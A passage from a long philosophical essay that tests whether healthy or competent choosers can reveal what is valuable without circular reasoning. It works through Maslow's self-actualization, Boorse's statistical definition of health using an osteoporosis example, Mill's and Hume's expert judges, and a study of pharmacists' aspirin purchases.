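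Maslow could not have avoided the circularity by dropping the admirable traits from his criteria. If self-actualization means only the full use of one's talents, a gifted swindler qualifies. Bland (2023), in *I-It Versus I-Thou Science and Society*, attributes this "anything-goes" criticism to Smith and others and calls it erroneous. He responds by citing Waterman's recent concept of maldaimonia, which separates ethical from unethical ways of pursuing personal fulfilment. The concept excludes the swindler, but only by adding a moral standard to the criteria, which makes them circular again.

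### Seven reasons for preferring growth

In a 1964 appendix to *Religions, Values, and Peak-Experiences*, Maslow says that therapists and teachers should encourage people to grow towards self-actualization, and not to regress out of fear, hostility or laziness. He then raises an objection to this himself, asking why it is not "a covert smuggling in of the arbitrary, concealed values of the therapist".

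He gives seven reasons, four of which concern things a researcher could observe: growth improves people's health and enjoyment, it helps them survive, healthy babies tend to choose it, and it emerges in therapy that tries only to uncover the patient's own nature. The reason about health also includes a claim about what an informed person would choose. The other three appeal to an ideal of the species, since growth uses human capacities, fulfils the definition of a human being and brings people closer to the species' best specimens.

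**Observable outcomes.** The health benefits range from less insomnia and indigestion to longer life, good teeth and good feet. This is the most useful of the seven reasons because a researcher could measure many of these benefits without knowing what anyone values. But she would also have to identify growth choices without looking at their results. Otherwise Maslow's claim would be true by definition, because a growth choice would simply be whichever one turned out to be healthier. If a growth choice instead meant taking a demanding job over a safe one, the claim could turn out to be false, since people who take demanding jobs may sleep worse.

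The benefits may also conflict. Maslow lists both more happiness and more "peak-experiences", his term for moments of intense joy or awe. But Compton reports Maslow's later impression that self-actualizing people who had such experiences were less happy than those who did not, because human failings saddened them more.

Maslow admits that regression sometimes serves an individual's survival better when resources are scarce, but he replies that this individual survives at other people's expense. That may be a good moral objection to regression, but it does not follow from the facts about survival.

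Davis herself pointed out that adults had chosen the menu in her experiment with babies, which weakens it as evidence. Maslow adds that a few babies choose badly and get sick, though Davis reported none among her fifteen. He also says that children do not choose discipline, restraint or delay even when these are good for them, and that adults must therefore control the children. An observer who accepts this can't use children's free choices to show that these virtues are good.

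Maslow argues that patients in therapy often end up with personal tastes and values quite unlike their therapist's, so the therapist cannot have implanted them. This is reasonable evidence about those personal values, but the dispute is about the values Maslow thinks all human beings share. A patient and therapist should agree on these if Maslow is right, but they would also agree if the therapist had passed on his own views.

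Maslow claims that, "in principle" and under good conditions, a person who could see all the likely consequences of growth and of regression would always choose growth. This is a claim about informed preference, meaning what someone would want if he knew the relevant facts and reasoned well. Nobody can see all the consequences of two different lives, and Maslow's two qualifications would excuse almost any exception.

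Some of his smaller predictions are easier to test. In an example that Underwood describes, someone used to cheap wine tastes a series of wines from the cheapest to the most expensive. Maslow predicts that most people will eventually agree with the connoisseurs. If most drinkers still preferred the cheap wine when the prices were hidden, the prediction would be false. If they came to prefer the expensive wine, that could mean either that they had learned to notice what had been good about it all along or that they had acquired a new taste, as people do for many things they try repeatedly.

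Maslow compares the self-actualizing person to "the most tigerish tiger" and to the type specimen that a biologist uses to define a species. But a type specimen only fixes which species a name refers to, and it need not be typical of that species, let alone its best member. He also mentions judges who select the healthiest young man or woman at meetings of 4-H, an American youth organisation. These judges do pick a best specimen, but they first need a standard of health.

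The idea of being more fully human has the same gap. Humans are unusual in both composing music and building prisons, and the definition of the species does not settle which of these the best human should do. People are capable of both cruelty and kindness, and Maslow did not want them to develop both capacities fully. He came close to acknowledging the problem in a 1969 article that Bland quotes, where he wrote that humanity now directs its own evolution, and that evolution means selecting "and therefore choosing and deciding, and this means valuing".

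### Good conditions

Maslow's argument relies only on choices that people make under good conditions, which he defines mainly as the conditions of a truly free choice. Everything the person might need is available and plentiful, and nobody forces, rewards or punishes her. The options are close together, and she has enough time to decide. Habit, conditioning and "arbitrary" cultural judgements have not settled the choice beforehand.

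Underwood reports that Maslow elsewhere adds that the chooser must feel secure, know her alternatives and preferably be mature. In the Scientific American article *There Is No One Way to Live a Good Life*, the psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman quotes Maslow as also requiring full access to the truth, which a censor or a town's only newspaper might deny. Kaufman adds that Maslow believed, "perhaps too optimistically", that people in the best conditions naturally move towards full humanness.

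Probably no one could meet all these conditions at once. Davis's infants had no food habits, but they also knew nothing about food. An adult who knows enough to choose well acquired that knowledge in some culture, along with the culture's tastes. Maslow objects only to cultural judgements that are biologically arbitrary, but to identify those, an observer would already need to know what human nature requires, which is what people's choices were supposed to show.

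The appendix also widens the definition to cover children and the "higher needs" for love, belonging and respect, which only other people can satisfy. Good conditions now include benevolent elders, neighbours who do their share of the work, and a "good culture" that meets these needs. This is sensible, since a lonely and frightened child is unlikely to choose at her best. But an investigator who applies the wider definition has to judge whether a family or culture is good before she looks at what its members value.

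Maslow admits another circularity. He says that one can define bad conditions "circularly" as those in which people can satisfy their lower needs, such as food and safety, only by giving up higher ones. Suppose that a musician must choose between a secure office job and the work she loves. On this definition her conditions are bad whichever she chooses, so her choice doesn't count as evidence of what she values. Under good conditions she could have both, but then she would never have to choose between them, and an observer couldn't learn from her choices which she values more.

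He also defines bad conditions in a way that avoids this circle, as those of scarcity, hostility and conflicting interests. An observer can check for scarcity before anyone makes a choice. Compton cites a 2011 study by Tay and Diener, which found that people in countries where many have met their basic needs are more likely to look for meaning and fulfilment. This fits Maslow's theory, though such countries differ from poorer ones in many other ways. But Compton also quotes Maslow's admission that satisfying basic needs does not automatically lead people to pursue higher values. The absence of scarcity is therefore not enough to make people choose as Maslow expects, and hostility and conflicting interests are much harder to check for.

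### Later defences and measurement

Compton defends Maslow against the charge that he merely chose people he admired. He accepts that the choices may reflect Maslow's own ideal of mental health, but thinks this may have been unavoidable because every theory of well-being rests on value judgements. He suggests it may be better to ask whether a researcher has stated those judgements. This is a good reply to the complaint that the study was value-laden, but not to the complaint that it was circular, because a circular selection provides no evidence even if the researcher states her values openly.

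Compton also argues that people in many societies admired the same exemplars, and that many of Maslow's values appear in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. If so, Maslow's values are less peculiar to him than one might conclude from Smith's objection. But this support comes from public admiration and international agreement, so it doesn't depend on Maslow's studies of healthy people. Compton himself sees some merit in the criticism that the theory assumes a Western, individualist view of the self.

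He responds to the charge of elitism by pointing out that Maslow's sample included women and African Americans, and he names Harriet Tubman and Frederick Douglass among them. Both appear only as possible cases in the 1970 list in *Motivation and Personality*. Including them would show that Maslow admired people from varied backgrounds, but he could still have selected them for their values.

Other psychologists have replaced Maslow's personal judgement with questionnaires. Bland says that numerous studies have directly or indirectly validated Maslow's account of psychological health, and Compton counts 1,112 quantitative articles on self-actualization. People who score high on one questionnaire, the Short Index of Self-Actualization, tend to have more self-esteem and optimism and less anxiety and depression. Compton reports more mixed results on whether people progress through their needs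 in the order Maslow proposed. Wahba and Bridwell's much-cited 1976 review found only partial support.

Questionnaires repair some faults of the 1950 study. They put the same questions to everyone, including people the researcher would never have thought to admire, and they can produce unwelcome results. If high scorers had turned out to be more depressed than other people, Maslow's defenders would have had to explain why.

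But a questionnaire may also hide the circularity. The Personal Orientation Inventory, a widely used measure of self-actualization, has people choose between paired statements about values and behaviour. An investigator who selects high scorers and then reports their values repeats what the manager in Ana's workplace did with his questionnaire on responsible attitudes. Correlations with other questionnaires do not remove this problem, particularly when those questionnaires cover similar topics. Most respondents have also been university students, hardly any of whom would count as self-actualizing by the standard Maslow applied to his 3,000 students. Compton warns that such studies are not of people who are clearly self-actualizing.

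A better test would follow Dove more closely. Researchers could select people who sleep well, have little anxiety and are free from illness, without asking what they value, and record how they spend their time and money. They could then encourage a random group of others to live in the same way. If this group did no better than a comparison group, the healthy people's choices would be a poor guide for others. If it did better, the result would give some support to those choices as a means to health, whatever values they expressed. Those values might differ from the ones Maslow reported, because these criteria might exclude some of the people he most admired. Compton points out that Lincoln, James and Schweitzer all had emotional difficulties at some point.

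## Boorse's statistical definition of health

Anyone who selects healthy choosers must decide which conditions count as illness. If that decision required no value judgement, "healthy chooser" would be as factual a label as "left-handed chooser". The philosopher Christopher Boorse argues in *Health as a Theoretical Concept* (1977) that the decision requires none. His biostatistical theory defines health as the absence of disease, and disease as a failure of some part of the body to work as well as it normally does in creatures of the same kind.

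The theory distinguishes disease from what people dislike and what doctors treat. Doctors end unwanted pregnancies, but medical textbooks don't list unwanted pregnancy as a disease. Cowpox is a disease even though catching it could save someone's life in a smallpox epidemic, and short sight is a disease even when it keeps a man out of the infantry. Boorse applies the same principle to farm animals, and holds that biology, not economics, determines what a healthy hen is like. So growing fast did not in itself make Dove's best birds healthier.

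### The definition clause by clause

In plainer words than Boorse's own, the definition has four clauses:

1. The reference class is a group of organisms with the same functional design, which in practice means one age group of one sex of a species.
2. The normal function of a part is whatever it typically does, in members of that class, to help them survive and reproduce.
3. A member of the class is healthy if every part is ready to perform all its normal functions when the usual occasion arises, at least as efficiently as is typical.
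4. A disease is an internal state that makes some part less efficient than that.

A reference class here is the set of people a doctor compares a patient with, not a reference group of good choosers.

The class is narrower than the species because bodies differ by sex and change with age. Being unable to walk is normal for a newborn but not for an adult. The philosopher Elselijn Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, gives the example of a testosterone level that is normal in a man but that most people would regard as a sign of disease in a woman.

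Under the second clause, the heart's function is to pump blood and not to make a beating sound, because only the pumping typically keeps its owner alive. Boorse accepts that biologists in different fields might measure functions against other goals, such as the survival of the species or of its genes. He chooses individual survival and reproduction because physiology textbooks seem to use them. He argues that whichever goal biologists choose, what contributes to it is an empirical question.

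The third clause includes readiness because many parts work only when the body needs them, so a man with haemophilia has a disease even if he never cuts himself. The words "at least" allow for a long-distance runner's unusually good heart. Boorse admits that only convention can settle how far below average a function must fall to count as diseased, but he thinks the exact line rarely matters, because most diseases cause deficits that are unusual by any reasonable standard. In a footnote he concedes that if the line varied from function to function because of value judgements, health might be value-laden in a "minimal way".

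He has also amended the definition. The 1977 paper adds that a limitation caused by the environment, such as lung irritation from polluted air, is a disease even if everyone has it. *Learning from disability studies to introduce the role of the individual* quotes his 2014 version, in which functions contribute to survival *or* reproduction. This wording clearly covers an organ such as the womb, which contributes to reproduction but not survival.

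### One woman's bones

Osteoporosis, a weakening of the bones that makes them break easily, illustrates the definition. Bones help people survive partly by bearing their weight without breaking. Doctors can't directly test how much weight a living patient's bones can bear, so they use X-rays to measure the bones' mineral density, which is correlated with bone strength.

Suppose, in invented units, that density averages 76 among women of 75 and 100 among young women, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of 12 in both groups. One woman of 75 has a density of 68. Her distance from the average, in standard deviations, is:

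*z* = (her density − class average) / standard deviation of the class

Compared with women of her own age, she scores (68 − 76)/12, or about −0.7. Her bones are typical for her class, so on Boorse's definition they are healthy. Compared with young women, she scores (68 − 100)/12, or about −2.7. The World Health Organization set the threshold for osteoporosis at 2.5 standard deviations below the average for young adults (Binney 2022, *Osteoporosis and risk of fracture*). By that standard, the same bones are osteoporotic.

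Many other women would be in her position. If densities follow a bell curve, about 31 per cent of women of 75 would have osteoporosis when compared with young women, but fewer than 1 per cent would be at least 2.5 standard deviations below the average for their own age.

Doctors also judge older men against young women, as Binney reports. Suppose that density averages 88 among men of 75 and 108 among young men, with the same spread, and that one man of 75 has a density of 74. His diagnosis then depends on the sex of the comparison class as well as its age:

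| Patient | Compared with | Class average | *z* | Osteoporosis at −2.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman of 75, density 68 | Women of 75 | 76 | −0.7 | No |
| Woman of 75, density 68 | Young women | 100 | −2.7 | Yes |
| Man of 75, density 74 | Men of 75 | 88 | −1.2 | No |
| Man of 75, density 74 | Young men | 108 | −2.8 | Yes |
| Man of 75, density 74 | Young women | 100 | −2.2 | No |

### Kingma's objection

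Boorse divides people into reference classes by age and sex, but one could also divide them by many other equally factual traits, such as short-sightedness or heavy drinking. Kingma points out that if heavy drinkers had their own reference class, a liver typical of heavy drinkers would count as healthy. Boorse can't exclude this class by saying that such livers are diseased, because his definition is supposed to establish which livers are diseased.

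Boorse says the right reference classes are natural and have a uniform functional design. Kingma replies that diseases occur in nature too. "Natural" can't mean common either, because queen bees surely deserve their own class despite being rare, and short-sighted people don't get one for being common. Uniformity doesn't rule out a class of people with a genetic syndrome, since they can resemble one another as closely as members of Boorse's classes do. "Design" can't simply mean whatever is in the genes, because Huntington's disease is genetic too. An appeal to natural selection would have to explain why sickle-cell anaemia, which selection maintains, is still a disease.

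Kingma then imagines a rival theory, the XST, which is identical to Boorse's except that it also divides people by sexual orientation. Homosexuality is a disease on Boorse's theory, because it interferes with reproductive function as measured against all men, but it is healthy on the XST, which compares gay men only with other gay men. Deciding whether homosexuality is a disease therefore requires choosing between the theories first, and Kingma argues that no fact settles that choice. She accepts that Boorse's definition is value-free once someone has chosen the classes, but she thinks choosing them requires a value judgment.

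### How far the replies succeed

In a 2014 reply that Binney quotes, Boorse says he is analysing a concept that medicine already has, whereas alternatives such as Kingma's "exist only in the minds of philosophers". This answers part of the objection, because which classes doctors use is a factual question. But doctors may have chosen those classes for evaluative reasons, and a definition that copies their choice would depend on the same reasons.

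Osteoporosis is a case where they apparently did. Binney argues that doctors compare old patients with young ones because they want to predict fractures, and compare men with women because they think people at the same risk should receive the same diagnosis. Boorse acknowledges that doctors judge older women by younger ones, and suggests that old age may not be a separate stage of the human design. Young adults would then be the right standard for all adults, though he recognises that this would make the menopause a disease. His suggestion also doesn't explain why doctors compare old men with young women, who differ from them in sex as well as age.

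If Boorse replied that the official cutoff for osteoporosis is only a practical guide to treatment and does not define a disease in his sense, he would be overruling medical usage, which his reply to Kingma treats as the authority. *Reference-Class Problems Are Real* (2024) adds that doctors diagnosing low bone density in children adjust the comparison class according to what they already know about health and disease. If so, the circularity that Kingma describes also occurs in practice.

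Other defenders of a factual definition concede more. *Health and Reference Classes* (2020) argues that critics who charge circularity demand too much of a definition. This is partly right, because anyone defining disease has to start from clear cases such as pneumonia and check that the definition fits them. The argument helps less with disputed cases, which have no agreed answer to check against.

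*Health as a Secondary Property* grants that Boorse's reference classes are not objective but denies that this makes disease value-laden. The distinction is a good one, because people can draw a line that the facts don't dictate without thinking one side better than the other, as they do between blue and green. Kingma's argument that the facts don't select the classes therefore doesn't settle whether values do. Schwartz (2014), in *Reframing the Disease Debate and Defending the Biostatistical Theory*, defends Boorse's definition as a proposal for how to use the word "disease" in future. A proposal need not match everything doctors now say, so osteoporosis is a weaker objection to it. But people need a reason to adopt the proposal, and that reason will probably depend on what they want the definition for.

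Despite this result, an observer can use Boorse's definition to select choosers. She can specify her reference class in advance and find out who is healthy without asking what anyone values. The choice of class may rest on a value judgement, but her selection is circular only if the class or the functions she measures depend on the choices she wants to study.

### From a healthy body to good choices

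If the observer applied Boorse's definition literally, however, she would have nobody left to observe. He holds that a person has a disease if any part of them is diseased, however trivially. Boorse (2024), in *Wakefield’s Harm-Based Critique of the Biostatistical Theory*, cites an estimate that about a tenth of the population has athlete's foot at any time, and repeats his earlier remark that "to the pathologist no one is normal". The observer will want to ignore athlete's foot and exclude only people whose diseases affect their choices. But to decide which diseases make choices worse, she needs some idea of what choosing well is.

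Wren-Lewis and Alexandrova (2021), in *Mental Health Without Well-being*, describe how Boorse extended his theory to mental disease in 1976. He needed mental functions comparable to pumping blood, and he took them from psychoanalysis, in which the id supplies motivation, the ego handles reasoning and the superego fits a person for society. Neurosis would then be a disease because it disturbs the id and the ego. Psychiatry was turning away from psychoanalysis at about that time, and Wren-Lewis and Alexandrova know of no replacement for Boorse's account.

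They find it plausible that capacities for judgement and choice help people survive and reproduce. But they doubt that anyone can specify which mental functions a healthy person needs, at what level and in which environment. Anxiety, for example, evolved as a response to danger, and it is hard to say how much is normal for people whose surroundings differ so much from their ancestors'.

A complete list of mental functions would still not identify good choosers. Boorse requires only typical efficiency for health, so an error that most people make is not a disease. The woman who expects tails after three heads may have a healthy mind, yet her bets will mislead an observer who does not correct for the error. Conversely, a colour-blind man has a disease on Boorse's definition but may choose a career as wisely as anyone else.

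Many people also knowingly choose against survival or reproduction. A nun gives up having children, and a firefighter accepts a higher risk of early death. If choosing well meant choosing whatever best served those two goals, both would be choosing badly, which few people would accept. If choosing well means something else, we can't learn what it means from the biological functions of the mind. Boorse can accept this, because he never claims that healthy people live better lives, and he treats how far anyone should pursue health as a question of values. But if health alone is no reason to think someone lives well, an observer needs some other reason to follow healthy people's choices.

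She might look for that reason in a richer idea of health, such as Maslow's requirement that people make full use of their talents. Boorse objects that such ideals are "not discoverable, but only advocable", because developing one talent can limit another. Nobody can become both the best sprinter and the best weightlifter that her body allows, so someone has to decide which is worth pursuing.

### The 1973 decision on homosexuality

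Until 1973, the American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder in its *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM). Suppose an observer in 1970 had used the manual to select mentally healthy people and then recorded whom they chose as partners. She would have found that healthy people choose the opposite sex, because she had excluded those known to choose otherwise. This would have been circular selection, but she might easily have missed it because psychiatrists, not she, had drawn up the list of disorders. A few years later, the same procedure would have included gay people and given a different result, even if nobody's desires or choices had changed.

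In Boorse's account, the psychiatrist Robert Spitzer justified the decision on the grounds that homosexuality can be seen as harmless whether or not it involves a biological dysfunction. The theorist Jerome Wakefield, who defines a disorder as a *harmful* dysfunction, links this judgement about harm to "evolving social values".

Boorse's definition does not require harm. He defends the view that homosexuality is a disease in his sense, though Kingma notes that he denies that this makes it bad or that anyone ought to treat it. Boorse argues that if psychiatrists require harm and other doctors do not, this casts doubt on whether psychiatry is a medical specialty. A gay man has a disease on Boorse's theory, is healthy on the XST and has no disorder on Spitzer's reasoning. None of these classifications determines whether he has chosen his partner or his job well.

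Wren-Lewis and Alexandrova argue that the DSM's categories still contain value judgements. To apply a phrase such as "clinically significant", someone must decide how much suffering or deviation from the norm is acceptable. They propose defining mental health instead as the psychological preconditions for pursuing any conception of the good life. An observer could use this definition to exclude a woman whose panic keeps her indoors, without asking where she would go if she could leave. This selection assumes that people should be able to pursue their own idea of a good life, so it would be value-laden, but it need not be circular. It could also admit both a monk and a banker, and the observer could not tell from their health which of them had chosen better.

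## Mill's competent judges

An older proposal for comparing lives such as the monk's and the banker's is to ask people who have tried both. John Stuart Mill used it in *Utilitarianism* (1861) to defend the view that happiness consists of pleasure and the absence of pain. Critics had called this a doctrine fit only for swine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill’s Moral and Political Philosophy* illustrates their worry with poetry and pushpin, a simple children's game. Earlier utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham could rank poetry above pushpin only if it led to more pleasure, measured by features such as intensity and duration. Mill thought that the pleasures of the mind ranked high on this measure because they last longer and cost less, but he also wanted to show that some kinds of pleasure are better than others regardless of amount.

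### The test

Mill holds that the more desirable of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people with experience of both decidedly prefer, regardless of any feeling that they are morally obliged to prefer it. His test for superiority in quality is stricter, because the judges must prefer the pleasure even though they know it brings more discontent, and must refuse to give it up for any quantity of the other that their nature allows them to enjoy.

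Mill calls it "an unquestionable fact" that people who know both kinds of pleasure, and can enjoy both, prefer a life that uses their higher faculties, such as intellect and imagination. He cites no record of what anyone actually chose. He says no intelligent person would agree to become a fool, even if convinced that fools are more satisfied, and that a fool who disagrees knows only his own side of the question.

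Philosophers disagree about how strong the judges' preference must be. *Liberty and the Higher Pleasures* (2008) describes Mill's higher pleasures as those that experienced judges prefer lexically. In a lexical ranking, as in a dictionary, later items matter only when the first is tied, so the smallest amount of poetry would beat any amount of pushpin. Beaumont (2021) argues in *J. S. Mill on Higher Pleasures and Modes of Existence* that Mill's passage does not establish this reading by itself, though other evidence may support it. A weaker reading is easier to believe, since a woman may refuse to give up poetry altogether for a lifetime of pushpin yet happily skip one poem for an evening's game.

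Mill excludes preferences based on moral obligation because he wants to know which pleasure is better as a pleasure, and someone who reads scripture out of duty may not enjoy it. One of his own examples seems to break this rule. He says that no person "of feeling and conscience" would choose to be selfish and base, but someone who refuses for reasons of conscience is acting on a moral obligation.

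### Evidence of value or its source

If nearly all the qualified judges prefer poetry, their preference may be evidence that poetry is better, as agreement among doctors is evidence that a patient has pneumonia. The judges could then all be wrong, so an observer must show that they tend to get the answer right. Alternatively, their preference may be what makes poetry better, as votes make someone president. In that case they couldn't be wrong, but the observer must explain why their preferences should settle the matter for everyone else.

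Mill's wording supports both views. He presents the test as an answer to what "makes one pleasure more valuable than another", and he allows no appeal from the judges' verdict. But he also says that the judges' preference justifies us in ascribing higher quality to a pleasure, and he explains that preference mainly by their "sense of dignity".

The nineteenth-century philosopher T. H. Green thought this appeal to dignity undermined Mill's theory. If the judges prefer poetry because they see that it belongs to a more dignified life, then poetry was already more valuable before they preferred it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to Socrates' argument about piety. If the gods love pious acts because those acts are pious, their love can't be what makes the acts pious. Green's point is a serious objection to Mill because Mill claims that only pleasure and freedom from pain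 are desirable as ends.

The encyclopedia turns the objection into probably the best modern defence of the test. It interprets Mill as holding that happiness consists in exercising the higher human capacities, that the higher pleasures are activities such as reading poetry, and that the judges' preferences are evidence of how valuable these activities are. This makes sense of Mill's suggestion that Socrates is happier than a fool although less content. But it abandons the claim that happiness is pleasure, and it requires some other way to establish which capacities are higher, which would make the judges largely unnecessary.

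Sturgeon (2010), whom the encyclopedia cites, keeps closer to Mill's stated view. He proposes that the size of a pleasure depends on its quality as well as its intensity and duration, so a higher pleasure is a greater one. But it is hard to see why using a higher faculty should make an experience more pleasant. One could define a pleasant state as one that people prefer and want to prolong, but Mill says that the judges prefer the higher pleasure even though it brings more discontent. And even if poetry is more pleasant for them, it may not be for someone else. Dove could test whether his best chicks' diet suited other birds by feeding it to them and weighing them, but Mill has no comparable test for pleasures.

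Mill's strongest argument for relying on experienced judges is that nobody has a better method. To find out which of two pains is sharper, we have to ask people who have felt both, and he sees no reason to trust them about how much pleasure something gives but not about the quality of that pleasure. This is persuasive for two headaches, because the sufferer only has to compare how they felt. But a judge who prefers poetry because it is more dignified is deciding what sort of person to be, and having enjoyed both pleasures gives her no special authority on that.

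### Who has known both pleasures

The judges' qualifications seem factual. An observer can find out whether a woman has read poems and played pushpin, and whether she enjoys both, without asking which she prefers. She could qualify and still prefer pushpin, so selecting judges this way is not circular. It is also more practical than asking what people would want with full information, since some people have tried both.

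But Mill describes the judges in several ways, some more demanding than others. At first they need only "experience of both" pleasures. Then they must be "competently acquainted" with both, and then equally capable of "appreciating and enjoying" both. A man whose school made him learn Milton by heart has experience of poetry, but it is less clear that he has appreciated it. If appreciating a poem means enjoying it, he can tell us whether he did. If it means recognising that poetry is a superior pleasure, then nobody who ranks poetry below pushpin has appreciated it, so no qualified judge could prefer pushpin.

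Later in the chapter Mill also asks for "habits of self-consciousness and self-observation". This is reasonable, because people who pay little attention to their experiences will probably compare them badly. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mill counts self-examination among the higher capacities. He is therefore choosing people who habitually use a higher capacity and then reporting that they prefer a life that uses such capacities. The selection makes this result more likely but doesn't guarantee it, since a reflective person might still prefer pushpin.

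The requirement of equal capacity should also disqualify some intellectuals. A scholar may have lost his taste for games and idle company, just as a labourer may have lost his taste for verse. Mill may not qualify either, since his father's extremely demanding education presumably left him little time for games like pushpin. Nobody can compare a human life with a pig's from experience. Mill says that Socrates knows both sides of the question. This is plausible for a single pleasure, such as drinking wine, but much less so for a whole life as a fool.

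### People who give up the higher pleasures

People often choose what seems to be the lower pleasure when a higher one is available. The philosopher Steven Hales gives the example of drinkers who prefer a can of Budweiser to a glass of Three Philosophers, a strong ale that enthusiasts admire. He says Mill seems to think that everyone would choose a sip of the ale over a whole case of Budweiser, which is obviously false. Mill is committed to that only on the lexical reading, but drinkers who prefer the can to the glass are a problem for him on any reading. Mill's first reply, as Hales presents it, is that such people are not competent judges.

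Mill offers several explanations for choices of this kind. Some people give in to temptation, like those who ruin their health while knowing that health is the greater good. Some are so unhappy that they would exchange their lot for almost any other. Others lack the time or opportunity for higher pleasures, or can no longer enjoy them. He says the capacity for nobler feelings is "a very tender plant" in most people, and dies if their work and company do not exercise it. He believes that people who devote themselves entirely to lower pleasures have already lost this capacity.

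Each explanation is plausible, but together they can cover almost any case. A clerk who used to read poetry might now play cards every evening. If she regrets it, Mill can say she gave in to temptation. If she works twelve hours a day, he can say she has no time to read. If she has plenty of time and no regrets, he can say she has lost the capacity to enjoy poetry. Unless an observer can check these explanations separately, nothing the clerk does could count as evidence against Mill's view.

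Mill's remark about lost capacity makes the test impossible to fail only if a preference for cards is treated as proof of the loss. An observer could instead check for the loss in other ways, for example by giving the clerk some poems and seeing whether she still enjoys them and notices what she used to notice. If she does, and still calmly chooses cards when she has time for either, she is a counterexample. Mill seems to accept that such a person would count, because he says only that it "may be questioned" whether there has ever been one.

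Mill's claim about causes is also testable. If the capacity is lost through lack of use, people with leisure and literary friends should usually keep it, along with their preference for poetry. It would count against his claim if many of them still enjoyed poetry but came to prefer cards. Mill reports no attempt to test this and relies on his own impressions of people, much as Maslow did when selecting his subjects.

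### Hume's true judges and Aristotle's good person

David Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* set out a similar test for art about a century before Mill. Hume held that beauty exists only in the mind, but he thought it absurd to rank the minor poet John Ogilby as Milton's equal. His standard was the joint verdict of "true judges", critics who have good sense, delicate taste, practice, experience comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. He said that whether a particular critic has these qualities is a question of fact.

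Many philosophers have accused Hume of arguing in a circle. Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, quotes the best-known statement of the charge, from Peter Kivy's *Hume's standard of taste* (1967). The charge is that Hume identifies good art as what good critics approve, good critics as those with the five qualities, and critics with the five qualities as those who approve good art. Kivy replied that only practice and comparison depend on knowing beforehand which works are good. An observer can check a critic's good sense and freedom from prejudice in other matters, and Kivy thought an observer could find people with delicate taste by looking for general emotional sensitivity.

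Windsor rejects this last step. Hume advised emotionally sensitive people to cultivate their taste, which suggests they do not already have it. Windsor thinks Hume instead escapes the circle through works such as Homer's, which have pleased readers in many countries for centuries. Critics can draw rules from these works and use them to test one another's taste.

Hume uses a story from *Don Quixote* to show how a judge's taste can be checked. Two men taste a barrel of wine and call it good, except that one notices a taste of leather and the other a taste of iron. People laugh at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. No similar discovery could show that Mill's judges had ranked two pleasures correctly. Even the key proves only that the men detected leather and iron, and someone else might like the wine better with those flavors.

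Lasting popularity is a less independent check on critics than the key in the barrel in Hume's wine-tasting story. Windsor notes that Caravaggio fell out of favour in the mid-seventeenth century, and that people usually credit his rediscovery in the twentieth to a critic, Roberto Longhi. If critics help to decide which works last, their survival isn't a fully independent test of critics. Kivy also objected that "good sense" expresses approval as well as describing someone, so Hume had only replaced a value judgement about art with one about critics. Windsor replies that an observer can identify good sense factually, but he accepts that someone must still explain why it makes a person a better judge of art, and he suggests that certain kinds of dance music may be best appreciated while intoxicated.

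Aristotle openly uses a value judgement to choose his judge, rather than claiming that the judge is neutral. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says that when people disagree about what is pleasant, things really are as they appear to the good person, just as we trust a healthy person over a feverish one about what tastes sweet. An observer must already know something about virtue to identify the good person, so that person's choices are not independent evidence of what virtue is. But readers who share Aristotle's value judgement can still treat the good person as a guide in cases they find difficult.

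### If qualified judges disagree

Mill first requires all or almost all the judges to agree, but later says that if they differ, the majority's verdict is final. If 55 of 100 judges prefer poetry and 45 prefer pushpin, poetry wins only under the second rule.

Counting votes makes sense if the judges' preferences are evidence of which pleasure is better. Suppose each judge independently has a 60 per cent chance of being right. A majority of 11 judges will then be right about 75 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. But judges with similar educations may make the same mistakes, in which case adding more judges helps much less. If the majority's preference instead makes a pleasure better, there is nothing for the judges to be right about. Pushpin would become the better pleasure if six of the 55 changed their minds, even though both activities stayed the same.

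A majority may also fail to give any ranking. Imagine three judges who rank three pleasures:

| Judge | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | Poetry | Chess | Walking |
| Carla | Chess | Walking | Poetry |
| Dev | Walking | Poetry | Chess |

Suppose that among three competent judges, two prefer poetry to chess, two prefer chess to walking, and two prefer walking to poetry. If the majority decides which pleasure is better, each pleasure is worse than one of the others and none is the best. An observer who instead treats the preferences as evidence of which pleasure is better has conflicting evidence and can look for more.

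Philosophers dispute how often Hume's judges would disagree. *Hume's Standard of Taste* (Aesthetics Today, 2016) quotes Malcolm Budd, who sees no reason to expect people with Hume's five qualities to feel the same about a work, and James Shelley, who holds that true judges never disagree. Hume allowed for some differences that are nobody's fault. A reader's favourite author may be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and Hume thought no standard could settle which preference was right.

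Mill could accept such differences between two higher pleasures. But if qualified judges also persistently disagreed about whether poetry is better than pushpin, and the observer could find no mistake on either side, the natural conclusion would be that the better pleasure varies from person to person. Mill could still recommend poetry to people who prefer it, but he would have no grounds for telling those who prefer pushpin that they had chosen an inferior pleasure.

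## Pharmacists and dietitians as model consumers

Economists have used experts' purchases to estimate how often everyone else buys the wrong thing, because some shoppers clearly know more than others about products such as aspirin. Comparing two brands of aspirin is also much easier than the task of Mill's judges, who had to compare pleasures as different as poetry and pushpin, and whose verdict nobody could check.

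### Who pays extra for Bayer

In 2013, the American pharmacy chain CVS sold 100 Bayer aspirin tablets for $6.29 and 100 tablets of its own brand for $1.99. The two had the same active ingredient, dose and directions. In *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (2015), Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues asked whether people who pay three times as much for Bayer are making a mistake. Bayer might be more reliable, or its familiar name might be a comfort, so they looked at what people who know about painkillers buy for themselves.

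Bronnenberg and colleagues took their purchase records from Homescan, a panel whose members scan the barcodes of their household shopping for the market research company Nielsen. The records cover 125,114 households and more than 77 million shopping trips between 2004 and 2011. The researchers also surveyed panel members about their occupations and asked them to pick out the active ingredient in each of five well-known headache remedies. The average respondent got 59 per cent of these questions right, compared with 89 per cent for pharmacists and 90 per cent for physicians and surgeons.

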